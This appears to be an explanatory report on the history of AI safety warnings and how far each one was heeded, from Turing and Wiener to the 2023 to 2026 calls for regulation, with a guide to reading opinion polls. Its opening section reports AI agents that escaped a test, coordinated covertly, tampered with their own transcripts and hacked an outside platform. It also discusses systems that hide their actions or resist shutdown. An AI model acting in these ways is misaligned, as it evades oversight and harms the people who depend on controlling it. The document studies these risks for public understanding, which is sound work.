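# Public trust in AI safety warnings: why calls for regulation met little action, and how attitudes have changed

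## What is an AI safety warning, and how can we tell whether it was heeded?

An AI safety warning is a public claim that artificial intelligence (AI) systems may cause serious harm unless someone acts to prevent it. Such warnings go back to founders of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, who worried that machines might escape human control. The heads of large AI companies now issue them too, and some of those giving warnings want governments to pass laws in response. A common complaint is that nobody listened. Checking that complaint requires separating the warnings by the harm feared and the action sought, and deciding what counts as listening, which could be anything from news coverage to a new law.

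### Why some researchers fear losing control

Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what a system will learn. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this goes wrong. First, the training target may be a poor stand-in for the real aim. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right without making the answers any better. Second, the system may draw the wrong lesson from its examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A system that pursues something its makers did not intend is called misaligned. The coin agent was harmless, and the concern is about far more capable systems. Gathering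 resources, avoiding shutdown and resisting interference help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well enough may do all of these unasked.

Until 2026 the evidence came mostly from laboratories. Then in July a group of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own) broke out of a test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Roughly 1,200 agents had orders to work in isolation from one another. They coordinated over a makeshift message board instead, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

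The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly to assess AI, discussed this incident in its first brief. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that people had neglected basic cybersecurity and, more seriously, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Making agents more competent does not solve the second problem, and better planning can even "strengthen the unwanted behavior", according to a passage of the brief quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that these systems will stay controllable.

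Whether the July incident was a loss of control depends on the definition. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the term for any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio and colleagues use it only when systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. People did stop the July agents, so the incident does not meet this stricter definition. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell is using the looser one when he says in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that "significant loss of control events" are already happening. A listener who has the stricter definition in mind will think he is exaggerating.

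Chan and colleagues argue that as companies hand over more of their AI research to AI systems, people lose both the opportunities and the expertise to spot faults, and a misaligned system could corrupt the development of its successors. They acknowledge that much of this is uncertain. Automated research might also speed up safety work, and systems may become superhuman in a few narrow fields long before they are superhuman in general.

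In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight worrying properties, such as strategic deception and the ability to self-replicate. For each study, three raters judged whether the test measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last question. The overall grade was "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the odds of losing control. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a halt to the most advanced AI work, so hostility to such warnings is unlikely to explain the modest grade. But the studies stop at mid-2025, a generation of systems ago, and none covers the events of July.

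### What the warnings fear and what they ask for

Catastrophe warnings are about human extinction, loss of human control or harm on a similar scale. Misuse warnings are about people using AI to do harm, such as by running a scam, breaking into a network or getting help with a biological weapon. In these cases the system does what its user wants. Present-harm warnings are about harms that AI already causes or is about to cause, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and job loss. These categories overlap, since fraud is both misuse and a present harm, and a warning about an engineered pandemic is a misuse warning on a catastrophic scale. The distinction still matters because a remedy for one danger may do nothing for another. A legislature that bans fake intimate images, for example, has acted on a warning about AI but has not addressed the loss of human control.

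People also confuse three different requests. The mildest is for more research. A 2015 open letter, for example, encouraged work on making AI robust and beneficial. The second is for voluntary restraint, in which companies choose to test their systems, publish safety plans or slow down. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such plans in 2025. They add that most risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of it into law.

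Only a request for binding rules is strictly a call for regulation, and these requests vary considerably. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report how far they have automated their own research. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, wants far more. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he compares the guardrails AI needs to nuclear arms controls and talks about treaties and institutions.

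Some warnings include no specific request. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but proposed no measures. Other warnings include several requests. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and until 2026 headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave three lectures in November 2026 in which he put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if companies build as fast and as easily as they can. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarises his remedies, which range from transparency and shared safety standards to international coordination. He also thinks the world should probably slow down now, which companies could do voluntarily or be required to do by law. A government that funds a research institute after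 such a warning has responded, but not necessarily by doing what Christiano asked.

### Four levels of heeding

Research on disaster warnings can help clarify what it means to heed a warning. *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (National Academies, 2018) reviewed decades of studies on how people respond to alerts about floods, hurricanes and similar dangers. People almost always delay between hearing an alert and acting on it. They first check with family and neighbours, work out what the message means, decide whether they believe it and whether it applies to them, and then decide what to do. A person can stop at any of these steps, and to an observer they will look like someone who ignored the warning.

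That research is about households, but governments have committees, courts, rival parties and lobbyists. A coarser, four-level scale therefore works better for warnings about AI.

A warning can be heeded at four levels. The first is attention, when newspapers, officials or the public notice the warning. The second is belief, when people accept that the danger is real. The third is the agenda, when governments or legislatures take up the matter for decision through hearings, bills or summit declarations. The fourth is law, when a binding rule results. Press coverage shows attention, and surveys can test belief among the public, though legislators' private beliefs are much harder to find out. Parliamentary records and statute books show whether the warning reached the agenda or led to a law.

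The UN panel's warning of September 2026 reached the policy agenda but went no further. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control" on the day the panel published its brief. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, noted a call for states to explore a new international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. That call does not commit states to creating the institution, and a declaration of this kind puts no legal duty on any company.

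The levels need not come in order. Officials can write a rule about a danger that most voters have never heard of. Uuk and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with its AI Act, lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess. Widespread public belief in that risk did not have to come first. A warning can also reach the level of law without the warner getting what they wanted, since a duty to assess a risk is much weaker than a ban.

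The disaster research also suggests why people might believe an AI warning but do little about it. The National Academies found that warnings work best when they cover the hazard and its consequences, the place, the time, the source, and exactly what to do. Warnings of AI catastrophe usually include a hazard and a source, but they seldom include a place or a firm date, and their instructions are for governments and companies. Someone who believes Christiano's warning has no obvious equivalent to driving inland before a hurricane.

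### Four things surveys measure

Polls about AI measure several different attitudes that get grouped together as "what the public thinks". Concern is the worry people report when an interviewer brings up AI. Belief in a particular danger is the expectation that AI will do something specific, such as destroy jobs or escape control. In June 2026, 71 percent of US adults said AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Trust is confidence in the person or body that issues the warning, or in the institution that would have to act on it. Salience is how much the issue matters to someone compared with other issues, especially when voting.

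Denise, an invented survey respondent, keeps the books for a plumbing firm in Ohio. She is more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, because last spring somebody cloned her nephew's voice and tried to get money out of her mother. She expects AI to mean fewer jobs, and hers may be one of those lost. She thinks the idea of AI escaping human control belongs in films. She has some faith in her state's attorney general, none in the AI companies, and no opinion of the scientists, because she can't name one. When asked what will decide her vote, she says groceries and health insurance and doesn't mention AI.

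Denise scores high on concern, high on one danger and near zero on another, low on trust in most of the messengers, and at the bottom on salience. A campaigner could truthfully count her among the Americans who worry about AI, even though her senator could reasonably expect to lose none of her support by not acting on it.

### How to read a poll

The first thing to check is how the pollster found the respondents. For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the whole population. Pew, for example, recruits its panel by selecting home addresses at random, so nearly every US adult has a chance of being included. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who typically join through banner ads or social media and often answer for a small reward.

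Opt-in polls and probability samples can give very different results. In a December 2023 opt-in poll, 20 percent of US adults under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* identifies it as a YouGov/Economist poll. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that when Pew put the same statement to a probability sample a month later, the figure was 3 percent. Pew blames "bogus respondents", who click through a survey as fast as they can to collect the reward. In an earlier opt-in test, 12 percent of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Opt-in panels can do about as well as random samples for some purposes, such as election polling. They do worst on rare opinions and on young adults, so a startling opt-in figure about how many young people expect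 AI to end humanity is worth checking.

The margin of error is the range that chance alone could produce in a random sample. At the usual 95 percent confidence, it is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. For Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of 3,488 people, the formula gives 1.7 percentage points if opinion is evenly split. Pew reports a slightly larger margin of 1.8 points, as expected when a pollster weights the answers to match the population.

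A comparison between two surveys combines the sampling error of both, giving a margin of about 2.5 points for surveys of that size. The share of adults who expect fewer jobs rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026, a change very unlikely to be due to chance. Concern about AI, as measured by Pew's repeated question, rose only two points between June 2025 and June 2026, which could easily be chance. The margins are wider for subgroups, such as adults under 30. The formula also assumes a random sample, which an opt-in panel lacks, so the margin reported with an opt-in poll overstates the poll's precision.

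Polls also differ in whether they survey all adults or only registered voters, who in the United States are older on average. Comparing a poll of one group with a poll of the other may show a shift in opinion even if nobody changed their mind.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. People tend to agree with a statement when they are unsure or have no opinion, which is one reason Pew Research Center says it would not have chosen the agree-or-disagree format of the Holocaust question. Even a carefully worded question measures only the topic it names. Pew's question on concern is about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", so someone answering it may be thinking of voice scams, homework or extinction.

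For the same reason, only a question that a pollster repeats in the same words, to the same kind of sample, can show a trend. When Pew's series began in November 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that they learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. By December 2022 it had dropped the explanation. Some of the difference between those two surveys may therefore come from the new wording, so it is safer to measure the trend from December 2022.

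## Who warned about advanced AI before 2022, and what answer did they get?

The fear that machines might rule people is older than the computer. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, traces it to the writers Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920. Computer scientists later took it up, and between 1951 and 2015 mathematicians, engineers and physicists repeatedly warned of catastrophe. Hardly any of them asked for a law. Most wanted their colleagues to think ahead or do research, although one of the most quoted wanted the dangerous machine to be built as soon as possible.

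### Turing and Wiener

Turing (1951) presented his warning, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on The '51 Society, a BBC radio programme in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. In his talks that year, he called machines that outthink people a remote prospect, but not an "astronomically remote" one. He thought that if they came at all, they would almost certainly come within the next millennium. Once they did, "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in *Mocking AI Panic*). He didn't ask for any action, and his listeners had little reason to act on a danger that might be a thousand years away.

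Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explained how people could lose control of machines. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He lectured at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, and the journal Science printed a version of the lecture in May 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues against the comforting belief that a machine can only give back what someone has put into it and so must always stay under its maker's control.

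Wiener's evidence was a learning program that played checkers (draughts). The simplest checkers programs gave fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, then chose the move with the highest total. The learning program also reviewed past games and changed the weights to fit the games that ended in a win. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, he reported, it could clearly beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had chosen the factors but could no longer predict how the program would play.

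Speed made this worse, because a machine could finish its task long before people understood what it had done. They might eventually understand all of it, but their criticism would come too late to matter. For the same reason, Wiener had little faith in an off switch. The operator of a fast machine may be able to stop it but not realize in time that he should. Wiener compared him to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work well but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

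He then asked what happens if the instructions are slightly wrong. In one of his examples, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine is trained to fight a nuclear war. It has to learn from a war game, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points in a war the country doesn't survive. This is an early description of the badly chosen training target that Bengio and colleagues warn about.

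Wiener thought the brain would stay ahead of machines at some level of thinking for a long time. When friends told him that a machine would play master chess in 10 to 25 years, he declined to make his own prediction. He asked individual scientists to use their imagination to work out where their new powers might lead, and to give up the naive assumption that faster is always better. He proposed no rule or agency.

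### What the programmers said back

Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program at IBM, disagreed with Wiener about what it showed. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage he published in Science in September 1960, four months after Wiener's paper. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from those by rules the programmer specified.

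Wiener had tried to refute this very belief, and Samuel's criticism did not soften with time. He later praised a different paper of Wiener's as level-headed, but contrasted it with papers such as the 1960 one and referred to Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

Samuel was right that the machines of 1960, which he knew better than almost anyone, had no will. But Wiener's argument did not require one. He used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broom with no desires of its own carries water because the boy told it to, and nearly drowns him. Samuel conceded most of Wiener's point when he referred to subsidiary intentions, since a machine can faithfully follow its programmer's rules to a result that the programmer did not foresee and would have badly wanted to prevent. Samuel could fairly have objected that a checkers program was a weak basis for worrying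 about nuclear war.

Robert Fano, a computer scientist at MIT, gave a different answer, which appeared alongside *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a magazine interview with Wiener. He said a computer could be dangerous in the hands of an irresponsible person, but so could a knife, and nobody would think of banning knives. Wiener's 1960 paper had not proposed a ban. Fano's reply is a sensible response to a warning about misuse, but it does not address Wiener's example of a factory owner who is responsible and only wanted to sell bottles.

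The same feature compared stopping the technology to stopping a river on its way to the sea. It said anyone who tries will be swamped, and that people should build dams and waterworks to control the flow. This is closer to an argument for regulation than against it, because somebody has to decide where the dams go. The article made "man himself" responsible for keeping the machines from getting out of hand.

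### The 1960s worried about automation, mostly about jobs

Wiener had no trouble getting attention. In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, Hong (2004) treats Wiener's paper as a symbol of a new way of thinking about people and machines, and describes a decade full of fears about machines. In the film *Colossus* (1970), a computer built by an American scientist takes over the world. A 1961 comic poem about thinking machines that outwit their masters ended with scientists afraid that the machines would "make mincemeat of Wieners". *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in the business magazine Fortune, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster.

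Films and poems show that people were aware of the idea of runaway machines, but not how many believed it. The practical argument at the time was about how machines would affect work. According to Hong, US manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Optimists expected higher productivity and less drudgery, while critics expected unemployment and a working life paced by machinery. In this report's terms, this was a dispute about present harms, and it had a more obvious constituency than the fear of runaway machines did.

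Some critics did write about control, but they meant control of society as a whole. The American writer Lewis Mumford described a "megamachine" of technology and bureaucracy that even the managers who supposedly ran it were losing control of. His remedy was to cut the system back until people could intervene again. He liked the story of the astronaut John Glenn, who insisted on flying his spacecraft by hand after its automatic controls began to fail. Hong quotes the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the microbiologist René Dubos expressing similar concerns. Legislators who agreed with these critics would still have had to work out what to do, and programmers would have found no particular fault to correct.

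### Good wanted the machine built

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, described how a machine might overtake people in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With a great deal more money, people could build one that matched a human baby, and with a little more, one that matched the baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a better one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

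Good expected the machines to cause problems by working well. They would cause overpopulation by curing diseases, and their efficient robots would put people out of work. Rival machines might also come into conflict, so he thought it desirable to eventually have only one, "under the control of the United Nations". He was proposing public control of advanced AI decades before governments had any reason to consider it. It is hard to know how seriously he meant this. In the next paragraph, an American machine and a Russian one meet at a summit, possibly by satellite, and decide to merge, which he calls a possible route to world government. He looked forward to such a machine and said nothing about preventing anyone from building one.

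An associate editor of the book added a note in response, doubting that even a very good artificial intelligence would make quick progress on the hardest problems, and gave psychical research as an example. In the next essay in the volume, on automation and unemployment, Oliver Selfridge suggested that being unemployed is a harder job than most and that people should be paid accordingly.

Good's more famous paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to his own note on the text, recorded in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded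 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's argument depends on the step from "better machines" to "explosion". If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, progress could slow down even with very clever machines working on it. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He had been more cautious in 1962, when he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this was unlikely. Chan and colleagues were still examining the same step in 2026, with AI systems that do some of the research.

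Good is known for warning of danger because of his passage about an intelligence explosion, and *TASRA* lists him among the scientists who gave early warnings. But Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, begins by claiming that human survival depends on "the early construction" of such a machine. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that later writers nearly always leave out that opening sentence, and often leave out Good's condition that the machine be docile. Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, published a book warning about AI in 2013, so he had no reason to make Good sound optimistic. He explains that Good saw humanity facing nuclear weapons, pollution and war, and, after calculating machines had helped to win the Second World War, thought only better thinking could save it.

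Good may not have held this view to the end. His longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. Even so, his 1965 paper is a poor example of an ignored warning, because he wanted research to go faster, and anyone who funded computer science in the following decades was doing roughly what he asked.

### Joy asked people to stop

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had helped create some of the software that the internet ran on. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in Wired magazine, Joy (2000) wrote that his worry began in a hotel bar, where he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil say that people would become robots or merge with them. The philosopher John Searle, also at the table, replied that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy was not reassured,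 because he had always thought of such machines as science fiction and a successful inventor was now telling him they were close.

Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics, by which he meant intelligent machines. Unlike a bomb, an engineered virus or a self-copying robot may spread. Nuclear weapons also needed rare materials and large, guarded facilities, while the new technologies might need only knowledge, so a small group or a single person could do enormous damage. He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and thought this could be enough for an intelligent robot.

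On AI itself, Joy relied on two other people's scenarios. In the first, which requires no machine rebellion, people hand decisions to machines because the machines decide better. Society then becomes too complicated for people to take the decisions back, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy admitted, with some discomfort, that this scenario came from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. In the second, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, robot-run industries compete for matter, energy and space, prices rise beyond what humans can pay, and biological people die out. Moravec added that taxes and other government coercion could delay this, perhaps for a long time.

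Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that people would stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, which it made unilaterally before the 1972 treaty banned them. The government had concluded that such weapons would be expensive to create but easy for others to copy. Joy wanted a similar verification system on a much larger scale. He also wanted engineers to adopt a code of ethics and be willing to blow the whistle, even if they suffered for it.

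Joy's proposal for treaties and verification comes closer to a call for regulation than anything Turing, Wiener or Good wrote, because it would mean binding rules. Joy also acknowledged obstacles. Military and civilian nuclear work had been reasonably easy to separate, and radioactivity made tests detectable. The new technologies were thoroughly commercial, so inspectors would have to look inside companies, and companies would object. He recounted the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control but was never adopted by the United Nations. The verification system he wanted to copy also barely existed, because the 1972 treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors.

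Joy's next steps were far smaller than his remedy. He had raised the subject at two Aspen Institute events and proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up together with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss arms control. He did not propose a bill or name an authority that should write one. His essay also covered engineered plagues and "gray goo", a swarm of tiny machines that eats the biosphere, so a politician who took him seriously in 2000 might well have started with biology rather than robotics.

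### Gradual, familiar or inevitable

Joy tried his argument on friends before he published it and recorded their answers. Danny Hillis, who had built one of the most powerful parallel computers of the time, thought the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This is a fair answer about humans merging with robots, which is what Hillis was discussing. It works less well against the scenario in which people drift into dependence, because they would do so by getting used to each step.

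Others told Joy that none of this was new, since experts had written about it and the universities were full of bioethicists who studied it all day. On the four-level scale, these people had given the warning their attention and perhaps their belief, and they treated that as enough. Joy objected that knowing about a danger is no reason not to act on it. He was describing his own circle, though, so his account is evidence of how some prominent technologists reacted, but not of how the public or Congress did.

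In a rebuttal that October, *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were a better response than giving up the research. He agreed with Joy that the technology could end very badly, but they disagreed about whether anyone could stop it. Joy quotes him as putting humanity's chances of making it through at "better than even", and as adding that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

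Kurzweil had the stronger argument on that point, given the evidence available in 2000. The United States gave up biological weapons because it judged it would be safer without them. Computing, by contrast, was making its owners rich, and by Joy's own account nobody could neatly separate the dangerous part from the rest. But calling technology that did not yet exist "inevitable" was a strong claim, and a failure to stop all research would not rule out binding limits on some of it. Guidelines are also voluntary, so a company can decline to follow them.

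### An institute, a book and some famous names

By the early 2000s the idea of superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any human, had a small literature, its own critics and an organisation, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a reply to some of the critics in the journal Futures in 2003, as the bibliography of *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) records. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's argument and gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and colleagues accepted Good's reasoning, but they wanted to prepare against the explosion he had welcomed as a rescue.

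Barrat brought a version of this to general readers in 2013. His technical complaint was about artificial neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from large amounts of data. Barrat wrote that anyone can inspect a network's inputs and outputs, but nobody understands what happens in between, so nobody can verify that it is safe. Wiener had the same worry about the checkers program, but neural networks were about to become much more important. Good had guessed in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

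In 2014 Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*, and the physicist Stephen Hawking made the subject more famous than it had been before. Hawking, the physicists Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in The Huffington Post that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and "might also be the last". That December Hawking told the BBC that AIs would supersede humans. *Mocking AI Panic* notes that Turing had used the same word, "superseded", on the radio in 1951. Hawking's name guaranteed headlines but added no new evidence, and of the four men only Russell worked on AI.

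The warnings quickly drew replies. In November 2014 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published a conversation called "The Myth of AI" on the website Edge, and four days later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a list of three misconceptions it saw in the discussion. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists many more objections from these years, including one titled "AI Won't Seek to Dominate Humanity Says Facebook's Head of AI", another with a title about the Terminator not coming, and a 2017 piece called "Please, No More Mentioning of 'AI Safety'!".

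It was reasonable to object to the Terminator image, because no AI system of the mid-2010s showed any sign of wanting power, and newspaper readers who pictured a murderous robot had the wrong idea. But like Samuel's answer in 1960, this objection overlooked that a system could resist being switched off without wanting to dominate anybody. Lack of evidence was the better objection. In 2014 the case for catastrophe was still largely an argument about machines that nobody had built, and someone could follow every step of it and reasonably wait to see whether anyone would build them.

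The open letter of January 2015 asked only for research. Even people sceptical of the warnings could support this as ordinary good engineering, and universities, foundations and companies could pay for it without a legislative vote.

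## What became of the calls for regulation made since 2023?

The requests made after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 were much harder to satisfy than those in the 2015 letter. Scientists and company heads asked for a pause, a licensing agency and, later, a ban. By early December 2026, no government had imposed the pause or the ban, and the United States had no licensing agency. The European Union, California and New York had passed narrower binding rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The US federal government relied on voluntary arrangements, while stricter bills were pending in Congress.

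The last column of the table gives the highest of the four levels (attention, belief, agenda, law) that each request reached. The worry behind a request often reached a higher level than the request did.

| Date | Call | Request | Result by December 2026 | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter | Six-month pause in training systems beyond GPT-4, a government moratorium if companies refused, and a list of new rules | No pause; parts of the list became law in Europe and some US states | Agenda for the pause, law for parts of the list |
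| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman's Senate testimony | A federal agency to license the most capable models, safety standards, outside audits | No agency; a bill for mandatory government reviews in November 2026 | Agenda |
| 30 May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | No specific measure | A summit, an international declaration and safety institutes | Agenda |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | A bill in both houses of Congress in September 2026; no ban | Agenda |
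| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from AI company employees | Pacing of frontier development | No binding limit on pace; President Trump rejected a slowdown | Attention |
| 12 September 2026 | Dario Amodei's essay | Outside evaluators inside companies, industry coordination on pace, global cooperation | A voluntary accord that includes outside evaluators; no agreed slowdown | Agenda |

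### The spring of 2023

Three of these calls came within ten weeks. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange it quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk.

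No leading company paused, and no government stepped in. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. A laboratory that stopped alone would have fallen behind the others, so the pause depended on all of them agreeing at once or a government forcing them to stop. The signatories also wanted the pause to start immediately, but legislatures rarely write a rule within six months.

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability and revoke licences when necessary. He also proposed audits by outside experts and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. Senators discussed the proposal at the hearing, but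 Congress never created the agency.

The Statement on AI Risk followed on 30 May, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others. It proposed no measures, so a government could respond simply by taking an interest. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wrote that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. Three years later, Ted Lieu, a member of Congress from California who had signed the statement, introduced a bill on shutting down AI systems.

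### Bletchley and the safety institutes

In November 2023 Sunak hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the four-level scale, the declaration counts as belief, at least on paper, and as a place on the agenda, but it put no duty on any company. The governments also commissioned the scientific assessment that Bengio chairs, which granted at least one old request, for research.

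Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test models. Neither institute could require companies to hand over their models, so both relied on voluntary access. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names, and the institutes became the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States.

Testing continued after the name change. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the American center before releasing them to the public, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. This is a real response to warnings in 2023 that nobody outside the companies was checking these systems, although the companies can still withdraw from the arrangement.

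### Biden's order and its revocation

President Joe Biden went further on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. His executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to make companies tell the government when they were training very large models and share the results of their safety tests. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, or a one followed by 26 zeros. This binding rule on frontier models came seven months after the pause letter.

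The order mostly produced guidance. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) lists guidelines from the safety institute on preventing the misuse of capable models, and frameworks from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for managing the risks of generative AI. It also announces that Apple has joined the voluntary safety commitments that other companies had been making since July 2023.

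Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after less than fifteen months. He could do so alone because Congress had not put the duty into a statute, which only Congress could have repealed. It is hard to say the government ignored the warning, since it acted on it and later reversed that action.

### The European Union's AI Act

The strongest binding rules came from Europe, although work on them began before the calls of 2023. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, mainly targeted uses of AI that could hurt people in ordinary life, such as software that screens job applicants. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models during negotiations, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

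Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. Its developer must test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among the risks to assess. Together, the duties and the code come closer to addressing warnings of catastrophe than any US federal law.

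In 2026 the EU delayed other parts of the Act through an amending law, the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. It postpones the duties for "high-risk" systems by sixteen months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and education, so the delay mostly disappointed people who had warned about present harms such as biased hiring software. People who had warned about fake intimate images got a new ban. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus prohibits AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

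China also has binding rules. Since August 2023 it has required the providers of many public generative AI services to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The rules mostly cover what the services may tell the public, and do not amount to the licensing of dangerous capabilities that Altman described.

### A veto in California, then a law

California's legislature passed the first American bill aimed specifically at catastrophic risk from frontier models. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them over serious harm.

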